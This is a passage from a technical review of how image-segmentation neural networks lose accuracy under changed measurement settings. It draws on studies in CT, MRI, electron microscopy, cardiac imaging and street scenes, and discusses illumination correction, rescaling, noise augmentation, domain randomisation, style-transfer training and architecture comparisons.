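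Measuring the loss of accuracy requires images of the same patients reconstructed with different kernels, which are easy to produce if the hospital has kept the raw data. *A quality assurance framework for real-time monitoring of deep learning segmentation models* (2023) reconstructed the scans of 20 patients with seven kernels and compared the masks with correct outlines using the Dice score. It identified the kernels by the manufacturer's names. Plotting such Dice scores against the measured MTF and noise would show whether these physical measures predict the loss, and whether the result holds for another manufacturer's kernels.

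Some indirect evidence suggests that they might. In 2023, *How scan parameter choice affects deep learning-based coronary artery disease assessment* reported initial experiments in which a network's results became less stable as the kernel became sharper. That network graded coronary artery disease and did not produce masks. A sharper kernel increases both detail and noise, and the result doesn't show which of the two caused the instability.

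With a conventional linear reconstruction kernel, the MTF does not depend on the dose. Many scanners now use neural networks for reconstruction, and Meier, Somasundaram and Brady (2026) warn in *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction* that these can make both sharpness and noise texture vary with the dose. They therefore scanned a test object at 12 dose levels on each of two machines. A predictor for such scanners would need the MTF and noise measured at the dose in use, because values from a standard test scan may not apply.

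The MRI signal equation gives the brightness of each tissue for any timing, although no single function plays the role of T for tissue contrast. The natural predictor would be the contrast between the tissues that the network has to separate, such as lesion and white matter. Posselt and colleagues could have calculated this contrast from their simulations, but they related lesion F1 directly to the echo and inversion times. A correlation between contrast and F1 as only the echo time varies would be weak evidence that contrast determines F1, because any two quantities that rise with echo time will correlate. A better test would use pairs of protocols with different timings but the same contrast, and check whether the network scores the same on both.

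*Physics-informed brain MRI segmentation* (2020) instead gave the timings to the network as an additional input. For each of 27 people, it simulated 121 scans with inversion times from 600 to 1,200 milliseconds, all with the same correct mask. The network that received the timings measured tissue volumes more consistently across these scans than a plain U-Net, and its Dice scores were significantly higher. Part of the plain U-Net's error therefore came from missing information about how the scanner had produced the image, rather than from lost contrast.

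## When a small change in settings causes a large loss

The measures ε and σ compare the lens settings behind two sets of images, so they predict no loss when the settings are identical. A network can still fail on real micrographs in that case. *Generalization Across Experimental Parameters in Neural Network Analysis of High-Resolution Transmission Electron Microscopy Datasets* (Sytwu, Rangel DaCosta and Scott, 2024) describes networks that were trained on images of gold nanoparticles from one microscope session and tested on three other sessions with nominally the same settings. The networks worked well on images from their own session but failed on the others. The study first appeared as a preprint in 2023, before the simulations that found smooth failure, but it is still the best reason to check real images before trusting a smooth curve.

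### Four sessions at the same settings

In each session, the team imaged particles about 5 nanometres across, at 0.02 nanometres per pixel and a dose of 423 electrons per square ångström, and outlined them by hand. For each session, it trained five networks, tested each on a different held-out fifth of the images, and averaged their Dice scores.

The failures came mainly from uneven illumination. One side of an image can be brighter than the other if the monochromator, which narrows the energy range of the beam, shifts or if the camera's calibration is out of date. To correct this, Sytwu and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the brightness of each image, giving the particles less weight than the background, and divided the image by that surface. After this flat-field correction, networks trained on one session did much better on images from other sessions. Their scores on images from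 their own training session hardly changed, so testing them on held-back images from that session would not have revealed the problem.

An example with invented numbers shows how a mild gradient can do so much damage. The team rescaled each whole image by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then cut it into patches, eight across. Suppose the background has a mean of 1,000 counts and a standard deviation of 50, and the particles are 50 counts darker. In an evenly lit image with few particles, the rescaled background averages 0 and the particles average −1. Now suppose the illumination falls steadily from 10% above the mean on one side to 10% below it on the other. The gradient raises the image's standard deviation to about 76, so after rescaling the particles are only 0.65 darker than the background around them. In the dimmest column of patches, the background averages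 −1.15, which is darker than a particle in the evenly lit image.

The choice of rescaling also matters when the illumination is even. Using eight images from one session, cut into 211 patches, the team compared three methods:

- Normalisation sets the darkest pixel to 0 and the brightest to 1.
- Standardisation sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.
- Percentile scaling works like normalisation but ignores the most extreme 0.1% of pixels at each end.

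All three methods gave high scores on the training images. On the test images, normalisation had the largest drop and the largest variation between networks, and standardisation had the best and most consistent scores.

Normalisation does badly because it depends on only two pixels, the darkest and the brightest. If the counts in an image run from 750 to 1,250, a particle 50 counts darker than the background differs from it by 0.10 after normalisation. A single stray pixel at 1,750 would halve the contrast of every particle in the image, reducing this one's to 0.05. The team removed bright spots caused by X-rays, but only those more than 1,500 counts above the median, so this stray pixel would remain. Standardisation works best when pixel values are roughly normally distributed, which is usually true when most of the image is background but can fail when crystals fill it.

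The slide scanner that made its background pure white caused a similar failure in Wilm's study of canine tumours. In both cases, a list of settings would not normally include the cause. All four microscope sessions would fall at the same point on a degradation curve plotted against dose or focus.

The size of the drop between sessions is less certain than its cause. The five networks for each session were trained on overlapping sets of images, so the spread in their scores does not show how much a fifth session might differ. Training and test patches could also come from the same image, although the team assigned them in sequence to make this less likely. Any shared images would raise a network's scores on the session it was trained on and make the drop look larger.

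### Magnification and dose

With the illumination corrected, Sytwu and colleagues deliberately changed the settings. They first trained and tested networks at four magnifications, with doses between 420 and 450 electrons per square ångström. Changing the magnification alters the size of the atomic pattern in pixels. It also alters the noise, because a pixel that covers more of the sample collects more electrons. The following values assume a dose of 423, an ideal detector and a spacing of 0.235 nanometres, the widest between atomic planes in gold.

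| Pixel size (nm) | Spacing of gold planes (pixels) | Electrons per pixel | Noise relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 11.8 | 17 | 24% |
| 0.026 | 9.0 | 29 | 19% |
| 0.033 | 7.1 | 46 | 15% |
| 0.042 | 5.6 | 75 | 12% |

Networks did worse at every magnification other than the one they were trained at, and the drop grew with the difference in pixel size. The drop also depended on the direction of the change. Networks trained at 0.042 nanometres per pixel performed extremely poorly at 0.020, while those trained at 0.020 lost less accuracy at 0.042.

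Sytwu and colleagues suggest that rescaling causes this asymmetry. The background varies less at low magnification, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the particles stand out more. The lower noise in larger pixels would contribute to this effect. A network trained on low-magnification images can rely on this contrast, which is much weaker at high magnification.

The team then compared doses of 80, 423 and 884 electrons per square ångström at a fixed pixel size of 0.02 nanometres. These values come from an uncalibrated screen, so they may all be wrong by the same factor, but their ratios hold. Every network did worse at doses other than the one it was trained on. The team reports a slight tendency to mark too much as particle when the test dose was higher than the training dose, and too little when it was lower. Its counts of background pixels falsely marked as particle support the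 finding for higher test doses.

Standardisation could produce errors in both directions. Suppose particles differ from the background by 10% of the mean brightness, and the background texture has a standard deviation of 10%. Once counting noise is added and the image is divided by its total standard deviation, the particles differ from the background by 0.18 standard deviations at a dose of 80, 0.38 at 423 and 0.51 at 884. Compared with the images used to train a network at 423, images at 884 would have exaggerated particles and background texture, and images at 80 would have faint particles. The study did not test this explanation.

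Errors in a consistent direction are a problem when measuring particle size, because averaging over more particles does not remove them. If an operator raised the dose during an experiment, the particles could appear to grow.

Changes in the specimen reduced accuracy less than changes in the microscope settings. Networks trained on gold particles of 2.2, 5 or 10 nanometres all did equally well on the two larger sizes. On the smallest, those trained on larger particles did worse, perhaps because they relied on the stronger contrast of thick particles. Errors in the labels caused part of the apparent loss. In one image of 2.2-nanometre particles, networks trained on all three sizes marked two particles that the annotator had missed. The mask that the team judged better had a lower Dice score (0.760) than the one they judged worse (0.773).

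Transfer between materials again depended on the direction. Networks trained on silver or cadmium selenide did reasonably well on gold, but those trained on silver or gold did much worse on cadmium selenide. In most comparisons, networks transferred better when trained on images that were hard to interpret than on easy ones. Rangel DaCosta and Scott's networks, which were trained on simulated images, also transferred better when trained at zero defocus, where the images contain the least information.

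### Adding noise to high-dose images

If a lower dose reduces accuracy because the images are noisier, adding noise to the training images should help. Sytwu and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the images taken at 884 electrons per square ångström. They trained separate networks at different noise levels ρ, measured in standard deviations of the image, and tested them at all three doses.

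With a suitable ρ, scores improved at every dose, including 884, and matched or exceeded the average score of networks trained on real images at the test dose. Lower doses needed more added noise, and all networks got worse once ρ exceeded 1.

The reason this worked is unclear, because the added noise probably did not accurately imitate a lower dose. Relative to the mean brightness, the variance of counting noise is proportional to 1/dose. Reducing the dose from 884 to 80 multiplies this variance by 11, so an imitation has to add ten times the counting-noise variance already present. If counting noise made up half of the variance in the high-dose images, ρ would have to be about 2.2, far above the level at which the networks got worse. In the team's own comparisons, the best noise level also failed to reproduce the contrast or the roughness of the real images. The noise may instead have stopped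 the networks from relying on fine details specific to the training images, which would also explain the better scores at the original dose.

Choosing ρ this way requires labelled images at the new dose. The team therefore tried drawing ρ at random between 0 and a maximum for each training image, so that one network would cover a range of doses. These networks did well at doses of 884 and 423, but at 80 they were all much less accurate than the networks trained on real low-dose images. This may be because a random draw gives many training images too little noise to be useful at the lowest dose.

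Results also depended on the starting images. When the team added noise to images taken at a dose of 423 instead, the networks needed less noise to work on images taken at 80 but performed poorly on those taken at 884. A laboratory that wants to use added noise therefore has to test the method on real images at the lowest dose it plans to use.

### How sharply accuracy falls with dose

Tests at three doses show that accuracy drops, but not how sharply it changes with dose. Larsen and colleagues' series of real images, which follows one gold particle as the dose rises, comes closer to a full curve of accuracy against dose.

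The U-Net and the MSD-net both marked the whole particle only at doses of about 200 electrons per square ångström or more. The MSD-net began to mark parts of it at 20 to 30, so its decline from a complete mask to almost nothing covered a seven- to tenfold change in dose. The U-Net trained on doses of 100 and above hardly worked below 100, so most of its decline occurred within roughly a factor of two. The U-Net therefore failed more abruptly, though neither decline was a true jump.

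Larsen and colleagues describe the ideal curve as a step, with the network finding the whole particle as soon as the dose exceeds some minimum. Sudden failure can be better than gradual failure. A network that produces complete masks down to a dose of 50 and none below it is more useful than one whose masks start shrinking at 200, provided the operator knows where the step is and keeps the dose above it.

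The limit of 200 depends partly on the probability threshold used to draw the masks. A pixel counted as particle only if the network gave it a probability of at least 0.9. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the masks would include more pixels, and the area might stay complete at lower doses.

Changing the training data altered the curve below a dose of 200 but did not change the limit. At doses between 40 and 100, an MSD-net trained on doses from 10 to 10,000 marked about 50% more of the particle than one trained on doses from 100 to 1,000,000. A U-Net trained on the lower range detected the particle at slightly lower doses than the MSD-net, but it marked too much at higher doses, probably because it responded to noise.

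The team also varied how strongly the simulated detector blurred the training images. When the blur matched that measured on the real detector, the network produced clean outlines at high dose but needed about 25% more dose to detect the particle than when trained with less blur. With the least blur, the network detected the particle at very low doses but also marked the empty space around it. When trained on a range that included both the measured blur and weaker blur, the network detected the particle at low doses and produced clean outlines.

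All these networks needed a dose of about 200 to produce a complete mask, which suggests that the limit comes from the images. A rough estimate of the noise supports this. A square with sides equal to the spacing of the gold planes receives about 1,100 electrons at a dose of 200 and 110 at a dose of 20, so its brightness varies randomly by about 3% and 10%, respectively. Inside the particle, a network can combine many such squares to recognise the pattern, but at the edge it has only a few. This would explain why the networks could still detect the particle at doses too low for a complete outline. Because only one particle was tested, the result does not establish 200 as a general limit for electron microscopy.

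Sytwu and colleagues took images at 80 electrons per square ångström, which is in the range where Larsen's masks were incomplete, though the two dose scales may not agree. But networks trained on those images did better on them than networks trained at higher doses without added noise. Some of the loss of accuracy at this dose therefore came from the training rather than from information missing from the images.

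### Mechanisms behind a large loss

A mismatch in pixel values is the best-supported mechanism, because correcting the illumination largely restored transfer between sessions without changing the networks' design or the kind of images they learned from. A tester can run the experiment in reverse by adding an illumination gradient to images the network segments well and checking whether the same errors appear.

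A change in object size is also a plausible cause, since the filters of a convolutional network cover a fixed number of pixels. A filter tuned to a pattern that repeats every 12 pixels may respond weakly to one that repeats every 6. The magnification experiment is consistent with this, but contrast and noise changed along with size. Resampling the new images to the training pixel size would be a better test. If accuracy recovers, the change in size probably caused much of the loss, although resampling by averaging also reduces noise.

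Rising noise can sharply reduce accuracy even when brightness and size stay fixed, as it did in Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal's simulated brain scans. Retraining the network at the higher noise level would help show whether the noise had removed the information needed for segmentation or the network had never learned to use it.

The fourth mechanism concerns the network's output. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as images become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards one constant answer. This answer is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any image:

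f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where L is the training loss and yᵢ are the N training labels. With cross-entropy loss, f* is simply the share of each class in the training data. If particles fill 20% of the training pixels, the default is a 20% probability of particle everywhere. A threshold of 0.5 turns that into an empty mask.

Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds constants. Unfamiliar images matched the directions of the weights less well, so the signals from the image shrank from layer to layer, while the constants remained and increasingly determined the output. When the team set the image's contribution at a late layer to zero, the output came close to the default.

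A calculation shows how such a smooth drift could empty a mask. It uses the default of 20% and two particle pixels with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 on familiar images. It assumes that the part of the network's output that depends on the image shrinks by the same factor for both pixels, before the sigmoid converts the output to a probability.

| Remaining signal | Clear pixel | Uncertain pixel |
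|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The uncertain pixel drops out of the mask when the signal falls to about 62% of its original level, and the clear pixel drops out when the signal falls to about 32%. A particle whose pixels are all similarly clear could therefore disappear from the mask over a narrow range of settings.

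The evidence that outputs drift toward a default is fairly broad. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets of images or text, with three kinds of loss function, and tested them on shifts such as added noise or drawings in place of photographs. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small network to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the outputs came to the default. There were exceptions, including images deliberately altered to mislead the network, and the team does not claim to know exactly when the drift occurs.

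None of these tests involved segmentation. The effect could be weaker in a U-Net, because the shrinkage was strongest in late layers and a U-Net copies features from its early layers directly to its late ones. The mechanism would fit the missing particle areas at low dose if particles filled less than half of the training pixels. It does not fit the excess area at high dose, because a drift towards the default would shrink the mask there too.

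A tester could check for the drift by plotting the average particle probability at every setting. If this average approaches the share of particle pixels in the training images while the late-layer signals shrink, a drift to the default is likely. If the average rises well above that share, as might happen at high dose, another mechanism must be responsible.

### Comparing the two electron microscopy findings

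Sytwu and colleagues concluded that their networks were not robust to changes in microscope settings. A year later, Rangel DaCosta and Scott concluded that theirs failed "gracefully and smoothly" as imaging conditions changed. The two groups' experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Sytwu and colleagues | Rangel DaCosta and Scott |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Real | Simulated |
| What changed | Session, magnification, dose | Defocus and other lens errors |
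| Conditions tested | 4 sessions, 4 magnifications, 3 doses | 11 defocus values, then thousands of random combinations |
| Correct masks | Drawn by hand | Computed |
| Score | Dice | Cross-entropy |
| Networks | 5 per dataset | Over 6,000 in the two lens experiments |

The conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because one is about how much accuracy is lost and the other is about whether the loss is gradual or sudden. A network can lose most of its accuracy gradually between 80 and 884 electrons per square ångström, but three doses, the second more than five times the first, cannot show whether it does. For magnification, the loss grew with the difference in pixel size, which is closer to gradual than sudden failure. Only the failure between sessions was clearly a large loss after a small change, and the recorded settings did not include the relevant change.

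The choice of settings may explain much of the remaining difference. The simulations did not vary the dose or magnification, the two settings that caused problems in the real images, and the earlier study did not vary the focus. Both conclusions could be correct for the settings each team tested.

Focus may still have varied unintentionally in the real images. The operator focused by eye and aimed close to zero defocus, where ε and σ change steeply within about 2 nanometres. A loss that changes smoothly with ε and σ could therefore look abrupt to an operator who believes the focus has stayed the same. Focus variation was probably not the main cause of the failure between sessions, since correcting the illumination removed most of the loss, but it could have contributed to the remainder.

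The choice of metric could also make similar behaviour look different, since Dice can drop quickly while cross-entropy rises steadily. Averaging over many images would smooth the second team's results further. Only the first team's scores depend on hand-drawn masks, which are least reliable for faint particles, so some of the apparent loss on difficult images may come from errors in the masks.

Differences between real and simulated images are harder to assess. The simulations varied the lens errors but not the illumination or the camera's calibration, so they could not have reproduced the failure between sessions. An earlier paper from the same group, *A robust synthetic data generation framework for machine learning* (Rangel DaCosta, Sytwu and colleagues, 2023), gives a more general reason for caution. The researchers trained U-Nets only on simulated images and tested them on three sets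 of real images from two microscopes.

| Simulated training set | Images | F1, 5 nm gold | F1, 2.2 nm gold | F1, 2 nm cadmium selenide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulation | 512 | 0.710 | 0.740 | 0.681 |
| All simulation effects | 512 | 0.822 | 0.814 | 0.647 |
| Varied carbon thickness | 1,024 | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.620 |
| Optimised for gold | 8,000 | 0.915 | 0.808 | 0.648 |
| Optimised for gold and cadmium selenide | 8,000 | 0.884 | 0.863 | 0.731 |

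These are the best scores for each training set. On simulated images, the typical network reached an F1 of 0.95 with every set, so that score gave little indication of its accuracy on real images. More realistic physics raised the score for large gold particles by 0.11 but lowered it for cadmium selenide. Rangel DaCosta and colleagues conclude that testing on real images is crucial before using such a network. The shape of a degradation curve also needs testing on real images, because it could be smooth in simulation but not at the microscope.

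The amount of training data may also matter. In the same study, scores on real images varied widely among networks trained on small simulated sets, and the gap between the best and worst scores narrowed as the sets grew. The 2024 experiments on real images had to use small collections, so some of their networks may have failed because they were trained on too few particles. The broadest analysis of the 2025 simulations also excluded networks that had not learned their own task well, but the 2024 comparisons did not.

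The two studies' results on changes to the specimen are also compatible, although they appear to conflict. Real networks transferred fairly well between particle sizes and some materials, whereas ε and σ failed to predict the loss when Rangel DaCosta and Scott changed the atomic structure. A loss can be small even when these measures fail to predict it.

None of these experiments isolates a single difference between the two studies. Further simulations could easily separate several of these differences. The first step would be to take networks trained at one simulated dose and test them at 80, 423, 884 and many doses in between, recording both Dice and cross-entropy. If Dice dropped steeply while cross-entropy rose smoothly, the choice of score would explain part of the disagreement. If both changed smoothly, the next step would be to add uneven illumination to the same images. A large drop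 in accuracy would then suggest that instrument effects missing from the simulations contribute to the disagreement.

Tests on real microscope images are still needed to show whether the smooth result holds. An operator could image the same particles at closely spaced focus settings, keeping the dose and magnification fixed and correcting the illumination, then test networks trained at one of those settings. The particles' outlines barely change with focus, so annotators could trace them on the clearest image and copy them to the others after correcting for drift.

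## Training choices that widen or narrow the working range

Two networks trained on the same scans can score equally well on similar images but very differently on images from another hospital. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Generalizability of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Segmentation on CMR Images*, compared two such networks for cardiac MRI. Both trained on scans from 3,975 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. On scans from 600 other participants, both reached mean Dice scores of 0.94 for the left ventricle, 0.88 for the heart muscle and 0.90 for the right ventricle. On scans from 100 patients at a French hospital, the older network scored 0.68 for the right ventricle and the newer one 0.82. The networks differed in design and size, and their developers prepared the training images differently and varied them by different amounts during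 training.

### Preparing and varying the training images

All the training scans came from a single 1.5-tesla Siemens scanner and had pixels 1.8 millimetres wide. The French scans had pixels of 1.34 to 1.68 millimetres. A third set, from 599 patients with a narrowed aortic valve at six British hospitals, had pixels of 0.78 to 2.3 millimetres. A heart 90 millimetres across would cover 50 pixels in the training scans and 115 in the British scans with the smallest pixels.

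Chen and colleagues removed this difference by resampling every image to pixels of 1.25 millimetres, in training and in use. During training, they also flipped images at random, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and scaled them by a factor between 0.7 and 1.4. To measure what each step contributed, they trained more networks, each with one step left out.

| Step left out | Right ventricle, UK Biobank | Right ventricle, French hospital | Heart muscle, British hospitals |
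|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.878 | 0.750 | 0.783 |
| Rotation | 0.878 | 0.722 | 0.784 |
| Flips | 0.881 | 0.681 | 0.779 |
| Scaling | 0.876 | 0.596 | 0.752 |
| Resampling | 0.864 | 0.575 | 0.673 |

The steps barely lowered accuracy on familiar images. On the French scans, resampling and scaling each raised the right ventricle's score by more than 0.15. Both deal with size, but neither made the other unnecessary. Random scaling already covered the difference in pixel size between the French and training scans, a factor of at most 1.34, yet the score fell sharply without resampling. Removing a known difference therefore worked better than teaching the network to tolerate it, as it did when Sytwu's team corrected uneven illumination in micrographs. Scaling probably still helped after resampling because hearts vary in size, and many of the French patients had diseases that enlarge or thicken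 the heart.

Random contrast changes helped only slightly, so the team left them out. The scans all used the same type of MRI sequence, so this result gives little evidence of how much such changes would help with a different echo time or sequence.

Longer training also helped. The final network, with all four steps, trained for 1,000 passes through the data instead of the 200 used for the networks in the table, and its score for the right ventricle rose by 0.02 on familiar scans and by 0.07 on the French ones. In contrast, Rangel DaCosta and Scott found that networks transferred worse after longer training for some of their simulated defocus settings. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues applied the same random variations to the validation images when choosing which network to keep, so they would not have chosen a network that worked only on unaltered scans.

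The final network scored about the same on different makes of scanner. Among the British patients, Dice for the heart muscle was 0.85 on 142 Philips scans and 0.83 on 457 Siemens scans. Scores were also similar at 1.5 and 3 tesla, in both the British and the French scans. But Chen and colleagues left six patients with Dice scores below 0.50 out of the French comparison of field strengths, because a few very low scores could dominate the average of a small group. Based on the published group sizes, four of the six were among the 33 patients scanned at 3 tesla and two were among the 67 scanned at 1.5 tesla. This imbalance could easily be chance, but without those patients the averages don't show how often the network fails badly at either field strength. Chen and colleagues made no such exclusion when they compared Philips and Siemens scans.

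A network can also score similarly on two unfamiliar groups and still have lost accuracy on both. Scores for the left ventricle and heart muscle were each about 0.05 lower in the British hospitals than in the UK Biobank. Illness and different labelling rules may explain part of this difference. The 20 French patients without heart disease come closest to isolating the effect of the scanner, and their scores were 0.03 to 0.05 below those in the UK Biobank.

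### Simulating more variation than any scanner produces

Developers who simulate training images can cover far more measurement settings than they could by collecting real images. One approach, domain randomisation, deliberately varies the simulated images beyond what real instruments produce, in the hope that the network will handle any real image as another variation. Its best-known use in medical segmentation is SynthSeg, a brain MRI network that Billot and colleagues published in 2023. Training SynthSeg requires label maps of brains but no real scans.

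To make a training image, SynthSeg's generator takes a label map, deforms it at random, and draws a new mean brightness μ and spread d for every tissue. A pixel r that belongs to tissue k then gets the value

I(r) = μ_k + d_k · ε(r),

where ε is random noise. The generator adds uneven brightness across the image, blurs it and reduces its resolution, all by random amounts. The deformed label map serves as the correct mask.

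Grey matter may be much brighter than white matter in one training image and darker in the next. Real FLAIR scans vary far less, because T2 decay alone leaves grey matter brighter than white matter at every echo time used in practice. A network trained on both orders of brightness cannot rely on either, so it has to use the arrangement of the tissues.

Randomisation can also cover effects that nobody anticipated. The slide scanner that set its background to pure white misled a network trained on no other background. A generator with random background values would have prevented this even if nobody had foreseen the problem. But the equation gives each tissue no texture except noise. In a high-resolution micrograph, the regular pattern of atoms often distinguishes a particle from the carbon beneath it, so the same method would remove the most useful cue. A generator for micrographs would have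 to keep the atoms and randomise the lens, the dose and the background.

Training on a wide range of settings cannot restore information that an image lacks, as Larsen's team found at low doses. It can also make masks worse under other conditions, as it did for the team's U-Net at high doses. When the lens settings are known, researchers can also use the overlap measure σ from the simulated micrographs to choose the training range, favouring conditions that share the most detail with those expected in use.

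### Training on borrowed textures

Real photographs can receive a similar treatment. A segmentation network often learns to recognise a class by its texture, such as the grain of asphalt, and noise or blur destroys texture before it destroys shape. Hamscher and colleagues therefore replaced textures in Cityscapes street scenes with those of paintings, while leaving the outlines in place. Their method works as follows:

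1. Scatter n random points over the image and assign every pixel to the nearest one. This divides the image into n irregular cells.
2. Select each cell with probability p, and draw a random painting for it from a collection of about 79,000.
3. Pass the photograph and the painting through the first layers of a network that was trained to classify photographs. Each channel of the output records how strongly one local pattern appears at each position.
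4. Shift and stretch every channel x of the photograph so that its mean m and standard deviation d match those of the painting: z = d_painting · (x − m_photo) / d_photo + m_painting.
5. Turn z back into an image with a second network, and use the result to fill the cell.

If a channel has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in the photograph, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the painting, a value of 6 becomes 11. Both values are one standard deviation above their respective means, so edges stay in place and the original mask remains correct. With 16 cells, the procedure takes about four seconds per image, or a little over three hours for the whole training set.

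The team trained two kinds of network from scratch on the altered images. DeepLabV3+ is convolutional, so it processes the image by applying small filters. SegFormer is a transformer, which can exchange information directly between distant parts of the image. The last column of the table lists the published robustness score multiplied by the clean mIoU, which equals the average mIoU over all the corrupted images.

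| Network and training images | Clean mIoU | Robustness score | Average mIoU under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, original | 74.4% | 0.27 | 20.1% |
| DeepLabV3+, 16 painted cells | 63.4% | 0.54 | 34.2% |
| SegFormer, original | 67.8% | 0.33 | 22.1% |
| SegFormer, 4 painted cells | 58.1% | 0.58 | 33.6% |

Painted training doubled the robustness score of DeepLabV3+, partly because that score is divided by the clean score, which fell. The network gained 14 points on corrupted images and lost 11 on clean ones. On a mixture of clean images and images corrupted as in this test, painted training would give higher average accuracy once the corrupted share exceeded about 44%. For SegFormer, the threshold is about 46%. Ordinary training would work better for a camera that only occasionally produces degraded images.

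Accuracy on clean images drops mainly for rare classes. For DeepLabV3+, the IoU fell by about 1 point for road, but from 60% to 34% for motorcycles and from 65% to 35% for trains. Some classes also depend on texture more than others. In a second collection, of everyday photographs, the drop was more than 20 points for sheep but as little as 2 for bicycles.

Painting only some of the cells reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. When half of the 16 cells were painted, DeepLabV3+ scored 71.1% on clean images, 3 points below ordinary training, and its robustness was closer to full painting's than to ordinary training's. Partial painting worked about as well as full painting under added noise but gave this network almost no benefit under blur. It is therefore a reasonable option for a microscopist worried about noise from a low dose, but less so for one worried about focus.

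The best number of styles per image depends on the network. When each image received a single painting's style, DeepLabV3+ gained almost no robustness and lost 14 points on clean images. SegFormer did best with one or four styles per image.

One of the tests shows how the method changes the shape of a degradation curve. As Hamscher and colleagues lowered the contrast, all networks kept most of their accuracy down to roughly 15% of the original contrast, apart from a few that declined earlier, and most then failed sharply. Convolutional networks trained with several styles per image remained accurate at much lower contrasts, so their working range extended further. However, the test changes each pixel value I to

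I′ = (1 − c)/2 + c · I,

where c is the remaining contrast. Standardisation would undo this change almost completely. For this kind of shift, a simple preprocessing step could achieve as much as training on thousands of altered images. Real loss of contrast usually comes with more noise relative to the signal, which rescaling cannot remove.

It is less clear why the method works, but exposure to many different textures may matter more than a preference for shape. The method was meant to make networks rely on shape, and the results for DeepLabV3+ fit that aim. After training with 16 painted cells, its mIoU rose from 20% to 41% on test images with their texture smoothed away, and fell from 30% to 16% on images cut into patches and shuffled, which keep texture but destroy shape. But networks trained directly on smoothed images relied on shape even more, and for DeepLabV3+ this brought only a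 small gain in robustness.

### From computer-generated streets to an infrared camera

The corruptions in that test were synthetic. Stillger and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, applied the method to a shift from computer-generated colour images to real near-infrared images, where both the scenes and the sensor change.

Before the painting, they added a step in which they adapted an image generator to a few dozen unlabelled infrared photographs and used it to redraw the synthetic images in infrared style. Such a generator can easily erase a seat belt or merge two people, and the mask would then no longer match the image, so they constrained it with the mask's outlines, among other signals. They then painted some of the cells and converted them to grey.

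Both steps together raised DeepLabV3+ from 21.6% to 50.4% on street scenes. Painting whole images, which uses no infrared photographs, raised it to 41.6% on its own. A developer with no images from the new camera could therefore have gained about 20 of the 29 points. Some of those 20 points may come simply from removing colour, because the infrared test images have none.

The benefit was smaller or absent elsewhere. In car interiors, the best combination raised DeepLabV3+'s score from 32.0% to 44.3%, while painting whole images lowered it to 29.7%. Mask2Former, a larger network with a transformer backbone (the part that extracts features from the image), scored 59.0% on the street scenes without any of these methods. Painting whole images raised its score to 61.9%, but the other four variants in the main comparison lowered it to between 55% and 57%. Augmentation that helps one network can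 evidently harm another, so a laboratory has to test it on its own network.

### Network design

Without any augmentation, Mask2Former did better on the infrared street scenes than DeepLabV3+ did with the best augmentation. In this comparison, the choice of network mattered more than the augmentation. Mask2Former also had a much larger backbone, so the result does not show which of its properties helped.

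In their 2019 benchmark, Kamann and Rother studied architectural properties one at a time by exchanging parts of an earlier network, DeepLabV3+. They found that more accurate networks were usually also more robust, but one component designed purely to maximise accuracy on clean images made the network less robust to some corruptions.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, a later comparison of 76 whole networks, finds that those with transformer backbones keep a significantly higher worst-case score under corruption. The number of parameters is only weakly related to this score. Even the best networks lose a lot of accuracy.

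The division between transformers and convolutional networks is blurry. The benchmark classes InternImage, one of its most robust networks, as a transformer, although InternImage builds on a flexible form of convolution. In the benchmark's companion study of object detectors, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, came close to the transformers. Newer networks also tend to have better training methods and more pretraining data, and comparing published networks cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the design. Hamscher and colleagues trained both of their networks from scratch, which rules out pretraining as an explanation, and the transformer then led by only about 2 points of mIoU under corruption.

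Size seems to matter most for small networks. Chen and colleagues trained four networks, two of each design, on the varied heart scans.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Right ventricle, UK Biobank | Right ventricle, French hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, narrow | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| FCN, wide | 15.6 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| U-Net, narrow | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| U-Net, wide | 13.4 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

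The narrow fully convolutional network (FCN) has the same design as the older network from the start of this section. With its original training, it also scored 0.68 on the French scans, and it scored 0.90 on the UK Biobank. The new training therefore did not improve this small network's accuracy for the right ventricle at the French hospital, and it made the network somewhat less accurate on familiar scans. Chen and colleagues suggest that a network needs more capacity to learn from more varied images. If so, adding augmentation to a very small network can lower its peak accuracy without widening its working range. Once a network is large enough, making it larger may help little, which would fit the weak effect of size among the 76 street and scene networks.

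Skip connections may also affect how well a U-Net keeps its accuracy when measurement conditions change. They copy features from the network's contracting half to its expanding half, and these features carry fine texture that may change with the instrument. *Segmentation Model Robustness to Image Variations* summarises work from 2023 and 2025 in which Kamath, Willmann and colleagues compared networks with and without skip connections. They used ultrasound, tissue slides, MRI and CT, and varied how closely the object's texture resembled the background's.

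In 16 robustness tests, networks without skip connections did best in seven, standard networks in three, and networks with more elaborate skip connections in six. Kamath and colleagues conclude that skip connections improve benchmark scores but reduce robustness. The counts give this only limited support, because networks with some form of skip connection did best in nine of the tests, and a three-way split at least this uneven would occur fairly often if the groups were equally good. The tests also altered texture rather than scanner settings. Skip connections were essential when object and background looked very similar, so removing them is worth trying on an easy task but is not a general remedy.

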